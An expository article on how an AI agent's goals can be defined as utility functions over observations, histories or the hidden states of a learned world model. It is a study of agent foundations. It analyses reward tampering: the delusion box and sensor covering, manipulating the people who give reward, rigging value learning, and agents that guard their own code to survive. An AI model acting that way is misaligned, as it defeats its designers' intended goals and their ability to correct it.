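# Defining an agent's goals as utility functions over its world model

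## Agents, environments and utility functions

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information and selects actions. Theorists usually describe its goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The meaning of this function depends on what counts as an outcome. An outcome could be a string of sensor readings, a state of the world that the agent cannot see, a computer program that might be generating the agent's experience, or the result of one particular computation. For most of these, the agent has to rely on its world model, which is its representation of how its environment works, including the parts it cannot observe. Research on this choice belongs mostly to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, and draws heavily on probability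 theory, computability theory and the economics of rational choice.

### Actions, observations and histories

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, $a_1o_1\ldots a_to_t$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. The environment is a similar rule that gives the next observation, or probabilities of observations, for every history and new action.

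Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries observations back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent is outside the environment it acts on. The model also implicitly assumes that the action the policy chooses is always the one that happens.

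If the agent knows its environment, and there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, it can find the best policy by calculating how well each one would do. With two actions, two observations and three steps, there are 128 deterministic policies to check. Hutter remarks that this is unimpressive, because assuming a fully known environment removes the difficulty.

### Expected utility

An agent that is unsure what will follow from an action can still rank its options by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds the results:

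$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(\text{outcome of } a \text{ in } s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible circumstances. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a forager who finds a mushroom and thinks it 80 percent likely to be an edible paddy straw and 20 percent likely to be a death cap. A good meal has utility +1, death −100 and hunger −1. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, while leaving it has an expected utility of −1, so the forager should not eat it.

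The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 explains where such numbers come from and why it is right to average them. It applies to preferences over lotteries, which are options with stated probabilities of outcomes, and requires that any mixture of two lotteries also count as a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on the preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, and $C$ at least as much as $B$, it likes $C$ at least as much as $A$. Continuity means that if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. Preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet all four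 conditions if and only if the agent ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some function $u$ on the outcomes. That function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so $u$ and $3u+7$ represent the same preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

In the encyclopedia's example of inferring utilities from preferences, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Setting Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1 gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4, while setting them to 1 and 5 gives it a utility of 4.

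The best-known objection to independence was raised by Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. No utility function yields both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from each. Some philosophers take this as evidence against independence, others as evidence that people are sometimes irrational. The theorem also applies only when the probabilities are given as part of the options. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory extends the approach to an agent's own degrees of belief.

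The theorem offers no guidance on choosing the utility function's domain, because it starts from a list of outcomes and puts no condition on what they are. Yet the choice of outcomes can change which action is best, as the textbook's prisoner's dilemma shows. Two suspects each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Whatever the partner does, confessing is better if the outcomes record only the suspect's own sentence, but staying silent is better if they record both sentences and the suspect wants the smallest total.

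### Hidden states

Much of what an agent might care about never appears in its observations. The hidden state is the condition of the environment at one step, which observations reveal only in part. The usual way to write this down is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which consists of $(S,A,T,\Omega,O,R,\gamma)$ and a starting belief $b_0$:

- $S$ is the set of hidden states and $A$ the set of actions.
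- $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. Because it cannot see $s_t$, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each hidden state, and revises it after every step:

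$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely and less to the rest, and $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Without $R$ and $\gamma$, the remaining parts form a world model, which describes how the environment works but doesn't specify a goal.

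Under the Markov assumption, the next state may depend only on the present state and action. Hutter avoids this restriction by treating the complete history as the state, which allows the environment to depend on anything that has happened. But every state then occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, so the agent can never learn by returning to an earlier state.

### The universal prior and AIXI

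A POMDP presupposes that someone has supplied $T$ and $O$. An agent in an unknown environment needs probabilities for the possible environments themselves, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a general source of them in 1964. His universal prior is a probability assignment over all computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more weight. Take a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of fair coin flips. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

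$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so simple explanations start with far more weight than complex ones. Solomonoff proved that if some computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data, predictions from $\xi$ converge to the true probabilities. For binary data, Hutter bounds the total expected squared error over all time at about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length of the shortest program for $\mu$.

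The prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. This happens because some programs print the beginning of a sequence and then nothing more.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

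$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current step is $k$ and the agent's last step is $m$. The input at each step consists of an ordinary observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum includes every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Each such program is a candidate for the whole environment and adds its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. AIXI learns through this sum, because a program that gets any part of the actual past wrong is excluded. Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 11. The shorter has twice the weight, so AIXI gives it probability 2/3. If the next input contradicts only the shorter program, the longer one gets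 probability 1.

The square bracket is the reward still to come. To its left, each $\sum$ averages over the inputs the agent might receive, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see the input at step $k$ before acting at step $k+1$, so its plan can depend on that input. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the first action of the best plan, and AIXI takes that action. Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would turn the weights into proper probabilities, but the formula omits this step because dividing by a constant does not change which action is best.

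No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it is more a definition than a design, but it still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. This is close to true by construction, because the measure weights environments the same way AIXI does. Hutter also showed that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes a later result that AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour for some choices of universal prior.

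The goal in the formula is a sum of numbers that arrive with the agent's input. Hutter chose this so that people, as part of the environment, could dictate what counts as good. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow any continuous utility function on histories in place of the sum. They do so partly because they worry that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards its creators gave it. Their function can score any pattern of actions and observations, but histories still don't include the hidden state.

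### A lamp, a sensor and four kinds of goal

A simple hypothetical example shows the difference. A lamp is off, and the agent can't see it, only a sensor that reads "on" or "off". The agent chooses once between two actions. Its utility is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off.

| Action | Lamp afterwards | Sensor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| repair | on with probability 0.8, otherwise off | matches the lamp |
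| cover | off | reads "on" |

The agent knows all of this. If it chooses "repair", it always carries out the repair, but the lamp still has a 0.2 chance of staying dark.

The utility function here takes the state of the environment as its argument. It could instead assign value to the actions the agent sends to the environment, the observations the agent receives from it, or the agent's internal states, such as its memory and beliefs.

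| Argument | Version for the lamp | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| environment state | 1 if the lamp is on | a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist |
| observation | 1 if the sensor reads "on" | a viewer who wants a certain picture on the screen |
| internal state | 1 if the agent believes that the lamp is on | a person who wants only to feel content |
| action | 1 if the agent performs "repair" | a machine whose whole goal is to twitch |

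An agent can game a utility function defined over observations by covering its sensor. AIXI belongs with the observation-based agents because its reward is part of its input. Utility functions commonly combine different kinds of input. For example, the POMDP's $R(s,a)$ takes an environment state and an action. A question-answering system may value different answers for different questions, so its utility is a function of an internal state (the question it holds in memory) and an action. A utility function can also score the agent's decision rule itself, for instance by how closely it matches the rule that a human adviser would follow.

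Behaviour alone seldom settles which kind of utility function an agent has. If someone refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, the natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but a utility function on observations fits equally well if it gives a very low score to the experience of entering the simulator. The main reason to prefer the first explanation is that the second is more contrived. Some cases do allow a firm conclusion. If the whole environment is one switch and an agent flips it at every step forever, a fixed preference for one position can't explain the flipping, because an agent with that preference would stop at the better position.

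In the lamp example, we can infer less about the agent's goal from its choice. An agent that chooses "repair" may want the lamp to be on, or it may value the act of repairing. It may even want the sensor to read "off", since "repair" is the only action that can lead to that reading.

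## Goals defined on observations, and the delusion box

The most common goal on observations is reward, which reaches the agent as part of its input. The discounted total of the rewards is a utility function on histories:

$$u(a_1o_1r_1\,a_2o_2r_2\ldots)=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$$

Reward is therefore a special case of utility. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI can assign utility directly to observations, without using reward.

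In the lamp example, suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the sensor reads "on" and 0 if it reads "off". Covering the sensor guarantees an "on" reading, so "cover" has an expected utility of 1. "Repair" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The agent therefore covers the sensor, and the lamp stays dark. The agent knows that the lamp is off, but its utility function depends only on the sensor reading.

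### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward signal the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They start from preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, some utility function $u$ on histories represents them. If the reward at each step is the change in utility that the step brings about, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

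The drawback is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest action and observation. Bowling and colleagues show that this requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take one step $t$ and two possible continuations. Putting $t$ in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if their utility function has the form

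$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and $\gamma=1$ gives a plain sum.

Some simple goals fail the fifth condition. Suppose the agent wants the sensor to read "on" exactly once. Then "on, off" has utility 1 and "on, on" has utility 0, while a single "off" has utility 0 and a single "on" has utility 1. If the first reading is "on", the formula requires $r+\gamma\cdot 0=1$ and $r+\gamma\cdot 1=0$, so $\gamma$ would have to be −1. The first "on" reverses the agent's preference about the next reading, but a discount can only weaken that preference. A reward that depends on earlier observations can represent this goal by giving +1 for the first "on" and −1 for the second. If each observation also includes a count of earlier "on" readings, the reward becomes Markov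 again.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found similar failures when the designer states the goal as a set of acceptable policies. In an environment with two states and two actions, the designer might accept any policy that takes a different action in each state. No Markov reward makes all of these policies, and no others, optimal. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

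Goals with a hard limit on risk can fail even earlier, because they violate independence. Suppose someone wants as much light as possible with at most a 10 percent chance of burning out the bulb. They would rather leave the lamp off than use a bright setting with a 20 percent chance of burnout. But a coin flip between the two has only a 10 percent chance of burnout, so it is allowed, and they would prefer it to leaving the lamp off because it might give some light. Mixing each option equally with leaving the lamp off therefore reverses their preference, which independence rules out.

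Where the hypothesis holds, it concerns preferences over what someone observes. The observer can be the designer, who may see more than the agent does. For example, a person in the room with the lamp could send a reward of 1 whenever it is lit, so the reward would track the lamp. But the agent would then have a reason to influence that person or to interfere with the line that carries the reward.

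### Preferences as a probability distribution

A goal on observations can also be a probability distribution. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this approach, which comes from theoretical neuroscience and is called active inference. The agent has a goal distribution $g$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It tries to avoid surprise, where the surprise of an observation $x$ is $-\log g(x)$.

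This form can express any bounded utility function on a finite set of observations:

$$g(x)=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_y e^{u(y)}}$$

The logarithm of each goal probability is $u$ plus a constant. For the lamp's sensor, utilities of 1 and 0 become goal probabilities of about 0.73 for "on" and 0.27 for "off". An agent that only minimises expected surprise ranks its actions as before, so it still covers the sensor.

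Active inference adds a second term, which rewards the agent for gaining information. It subtracts the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation, which is how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about the state, from the expected surprise. Covering has an expected surprise of 0.31 and reveals nothing, so its score is 0.31. Repairing has an expected surprise of 0.51, but the sensor then reveals whether the repair worked, so the mutual information is 0.50 and the score is 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the agent now repairs the lamp.

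It does so only because it is curious about the result, and its choice depends on the units of utility. Multiplying every utility by 3, which would not change the choice of an expected-utility maximiser, raises the gap in expected surprise here from 0.2 to 0.6. The information is still worth 0.50, so the agent goes back to covering the sensor.

### The delusion box

Covering a sensor is a crude form of what Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a delusion box, a device in the environment with which an agent can alter its own observations. They divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and produces an output $o^e_t$. The box runs the program $d_t$ on that output, and the agent observes the result:

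$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can reprogram it to print any observations it likes.

Ring and Orseau then compare four agents modelled on AIXI. Each one values a history $h$ by

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility at the end of $h$, and $w$ sets how much that step counts when the agent plans at time $t$. The last term is the value of future steps, computed as in AIXI's formula with $\rho$ as the prior. The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$. The last two columns below give their expected utilities in the lamp example, where an "on" reading is the reward or the goal.

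| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Steps that count | repair | cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward-seeking | the latest reward | all up to a fixed horizon, equally | 0.8 | 1 |
| goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before | 0.8 | 1 |
| prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | all up to a fixed horizon, equally | 0.8 | 1 |
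| knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the step at the horizon | −0.68 | −1 |

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history, so this agent wants to rule out as many programs as it can. Programs in which the repair works have weight 0.8 and the others 0.2. After "repair", the remaining weight is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, for an expected utility of −(0.64 + 0.04) = −0.68. Covering the sensor rules out nothing, so its expected utility is −1.

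Ring and Orseau bound the value of using and not using the box for the reward-seeking agent. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the box can print the maximum reward of 1 forever. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, since the agent would receive at most full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P>1/(2-\bar r)$. If the average reward is 0.8, it does so once $P$ exceeds 5/6.

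The goal-seeking agent will use the delusion box on much weaker evidence that it exists. Because each step of delay halves the value of the goal, using the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal usually beats meeting it without the box. If that sequence takes three steps and the honest route takes ten, the agent uses the box if it assigns a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, to the box existing.

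The prediction-seeking agent will discover the delusion box before it understands the rest of the world. A predictor based on $\rho$ makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$. It makes fewer errors before learning that some box exists, because the environments with a box have more total prior weight than the true environment alone. Once the agent has discovered the box, it can have the box print something perfectly predictable, and it never has to learn anything else.

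The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because it already expects anything it programs the box to print. Using the box this way can at most rule out environments without a box. To rule out more, the agent has to let the inner environment's output through. Its utility is still a function of the history, so not every such goal leads an agent to use the box. The other three agents use it because they can give themselves an input that gets the maximum score.

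Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and don't claim the rigour of theorems. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument requires. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue only that a version that knows the true environment when it plans won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way, but this isn't guaranteed, since even AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour. The case against the reward-seeking agent is more solid, since it depends only on the two bounds and a high enough $P$.

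They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent behaves as designed, but its design includes nothing that people want from the world except information. In the lamp example, it would choose "repair" just as readily if repairs worked only one time in five, because the expected remaining weight would be the same.

### When the agent can die

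So far, the agent risks nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, while an infinitely fast external computer runs the current version. The agent is now mortal, in the sense that a change to its code can stop it from pursuing its utility function.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can become excessively cautious. Suppose one of its actions deletes its code, and the environment restores the code one step later. Once the agent assigns this pattern a high enough probability, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

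A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves in the same way as the survival agent, at least in the special case where the environment can replace its code only with that of a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero reward forever. The agent can still see what is really happening, because the box needs to alter only the reward, not the rest of the observation. The agent's reward is then 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so the best policy for reward is also the best policy for survival. Ring and Orseau argue that real reward-seeking agents with such a box would behave like this under reasonable circumstances. In the lamp example, such an agent would cover the sensor and then guard both the cover and itself.

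Using the box is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they generally have to replace the observations themselves and then can't see threats coming. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box. If the box looks too risky, the agent might pursue its goal without it. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, which it needs to learn, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

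### Dewey's alternative to reward

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from a similar objection. An agent that maximises reward tries to bring about futures in which it receives a lot of reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. If a person hands out the reward, the agent has a reason to predict and manipulate that person. Dewey's first alternative is an observation-utility maximiser. Its designers write a utility function $U$ on histories into the agent, which chooses

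$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_{\text{past}},a)\,U(h)$$

The sum covers every complete history $h$ that could follow, including the agent's own later actions. The agent scores each predicted history with the $U$ it has now. Replacing $U$ with a function that always returns 1 would not look attractive to the agent, because the replacement would not raise the score under the current $U$.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, find that this kind of design removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal or the function that computes it, but not the incentive to tamper with observations, which are the function's input. In their example, a surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it sees none. An agent can also mislead itself without altering any sensor, as when a cleaning robot points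 its camera at the clean part of the room. The lamp agent that scores "on" readings is an observation-utility maximiser, and it tampers with its observations by covering the sensor.

Because histories contain actions as well as observations, a better $U$ can fix this particular case. Everitt and Hutter translate a utility on states into one on histories by giving each history the expected utility of the states behind it. For the lamp, "repair" followed by "on" gets 1, while "repair" followed by "off" and "cover" followed by "on" both get 0. The expected utilities are now 0.8 for "repair" and 0 for "cover". But to assign those scores, the designer must know what covering a sensor does. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer would need to know every such trick in advance. Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau by defining utility on the hidden state of a model that the agent learns.

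### Learning which utility function is right

Dewey's main proposal is for designers who can't write down the correct $U$. His value learner considers many candidates and has a rule $P(U\mid h)$ for how probable each one is after a history $h$. It chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_{\text{past}},a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The inner sum scores each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable in that future. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and asking where the person is lowers utility by 0.1. If the drone judged every plan by its present utility function, which is split evenly between the two places, asking would score 0.4 and guessing 0.5, so it would guess. But the drone judges asking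 by the utility function it will have afterwards, which gives a score of 0.9, so it asks.

The same post points out that the inner sum is itself a function of $h$. If we write it as $\bar U(h)$, the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with utility $\bar U$. Value learning therefore doesn't introduce a new kind of agent, and whether the agent behaves well depends on what the designer puts into $\bar U$.

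One ingredient is a set of candidate utility functions with comparable units. Each function's unit is arbitrary, but multiplying one function by 10 changes its average with another. If home deliveries were worth 10 and work deliveries still worth 1, a drone that couldn't ask would go home even if it thought "work" was three times as likely.

The harder part is $P(U\mid h)$. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study rules of this form. They give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The child adopts a utility function that gives 10 if the answer is "banker" and one that gives 1 if it is "doctor". Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is then worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues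 call a rule riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected utility function in this way.

Riggable rules can lead an agent to accept a loss to get the answer it prefers. If the child loses 2 units by reaching the mother, whether judged as a future banker or a future doctor, asking her is still worth 8, so the child goes. But by either standard, asking the father would have left the child 2 units better off.

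An unriggable rule can still give an agent an incentive to tamper with its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black in a game of chess. One utility function gives 1 if white wins, the other gives 1 if black wins, and the agent normally gets the one that rewards its own side. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two functions, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the swap leaves the expected utility function unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

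To exclude this as well, Armstrong and colleagues require the rule to be uninfluenceable. There must be probabilities $P(U\mid\mu)$ that say which utility function is right in each possible environment $\mu$, and the agent may learn about $U$ only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(U\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(U\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The child's rule meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either parent then reveals the same fact. If the four pairs of answers are equally likely, the rule is unriggable but doesn't meet the condition. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, and that the converse holds, in expectation, if the set of environments is large enough.

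Suppose the lamp's owner is equally likely to want it on or off, and a display shows which. Switching the lamp on works with probability 0.8, and leaving it off always works. An agent that reads the display and obeys has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If the agent's rule treats whatever the display shows as the owner's wish, the agent can score 1 by altering the display to show "off" and leaving the lamp alone. Under an uninfluenceable rule, a message the agent wrote itself is no evidence about what the owner wants. Both wishes remain equally likely, so altering the display and leaving the lamp off has an expected score of only 0.5.

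Armstrong and colleagues also present a counterfactual method that makes any learning rule uninfluenceable. In the display example, the agent would estimate what the display would have shown if nobody had altered it. For this, the agent needs a model of how the owner's wishes reach the display, and the designer still has to decide that an unaltered display counts as evidence of those wishes. In Dewey's formula, that decision is already built into $P(U\mid h)$.

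## Goals defined on the hidden state of a learned model

An agent that values "on" readings covers the lamp's sensor because the cover makes the sensor read "on". In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a utility function that depends on the lamp itself. Since the agent can't see the lamp, it infers a model of the environment from its history and then computes utility from the model's hidden states.

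Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cared whether his dogs were happy, and he judged that they were, although they were out of sight in the kitchen. Watching a film changed what he saw but not his beliefs about the real world. Engineers already defined goals on hidden states when they programmed the model themselves. Hibbard added a way to define such goals when the agent still has to learn the model.

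### From a history to a utility

In the first step, the agent looks for the program that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$, given the actions in $h$. The other factor favours short programs, as in the universal prior. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that flips a fair coin produces it with probability 0.125, so the coin program scores higher if it is even one bit shorter. After 30 observations with 24 ones, the 0.8 program is more than 300 times as likely as the coin program to produce the sequence, so a one-bit difference in length no longer changes which program scores higher.

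AIXI uses deterministic programs and keeps every one that fits the history. Hibbard's programs may use random numbers, so a single program can describe a partly random environment. His agent keeps only the most probable program, which he suggests writing as a Markov decision process or a dynamic Bayesian network (a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others from step to step).

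In the second step, the agent takes this program, $q=\lambda(h)$, and considers every history $z$ of hidden states that the program could have gone through:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The designer's goal defines $u_q(h,z)$, the utility if $z$ is what really happened. The agent can't observe $z$, so it averages $u_q(h,z)$ over the possible values of $z$, weighting each by its probability given the actions and observations. It then plans with this average, $u$, in the usual way.

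For the lamp, $u_q$ is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. In the model, a covered sensor reads "on" whether or not the lamp is on, so "repair" scores 0.8 and "cover" scores 0, as in Everitt and Hutter's translation. But with Hibbard's method, the designer doesn't have to know what covering the sensor does, as long as the agent has learned it.

The average matters more when the sensor is unreliable. Suppose it is wrong one time in ten after a repair. The probability that the lamp is on is then 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, after an "on" reading and 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, after an "off" reading. These probabilities are the utilities of the two histories. Weighting them by how often each reading occurs gives 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the same expected utility as before.

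An agent without a model has no hidden states to evaluate, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility function. Until some step $M$, this function rewards only actions that help the agent learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) mentions one candidate, the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. After step $M$, the agent switches to its real goal. The designer can choose $M$ from experience with similar environments, or the agent can switch once its predictions are accurate enough. In a complicated environment the agent should keep learning, so it might alternate between the two functions.

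### Two small environments

Hibbard tested the idea on two environments whose variables are all either true or false. In both, the agent can overwrite its own observations, which gives it a simple delusion box.

One environment has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change as follows:

- $s_t$ is true if exactly one of $r_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ is true. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value.
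- $r_t=s_{t-1}$.
- $v_t=r_{t-1}$.

The agent receives two readings, $o$ and $p$, and sets four action variables, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If $b$ is false, $o$ shows the environment variable $s$ and $p$ shows the environment variable $v$. If $b$ is true, $o$ shows $c$ and $p$ shows $d$, so the agent chooses its own readings. The designer doesn't know the environment's variables and states the goal as a description. Utility is 1 when $a$ equals the environment variable that neither $o$ nor $p$ shows, and 0 otherwise. Since $a$ has no effect on the environment, the agent's task is to guess a hidden variable.

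The agent can infer from its readings that such a variable exists. With $b$ false, the readings usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. Keeping track of a place in that cycle takes at least three true-or-false variables, because two have only four combinations. If the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if the agent had not interfered, so the environment must store its place somewhere other than in the readings. Hibbard ran a program through 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the shortest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that after enough training the agent will very probably learn them. Once it does, the description in the goal matches $r$.

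Hibbard later put the agent's score at 0.99 per step if it leaves its readings alone and 0.5 if it always overwrites them. By his own equations, the first score should be 1, because $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, which the agent read one step earlier. This error doesn't affect his conclusion. After one overwritten reading, the agent has to calculate $s$ from older values and is right with probability 0.99. After 100 in a row, its accuracy is about 0.66 and still falling towards 0.5. The agent therefore leaves $b$ false.

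In the other environment, the agent can see the variable its utility depends on but has to predict it. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, while $r$ and $v$ count the steps. The single reading $o$ shows $s$, unless the agent sets $b$ to true and replaces the reading with $c$. Utility is 1 if the agent's last value of $a$ equals the present value of $s$. The agent can be sure of three predictions in four and has to guess the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its reading, the average is 0.5.

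Hibbard concludes that this agent won't delude itself either, but the example supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because once the agent has read a new value of $s$, the next three readings give it no new information. It could overwrite all three and still score 0.875. Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

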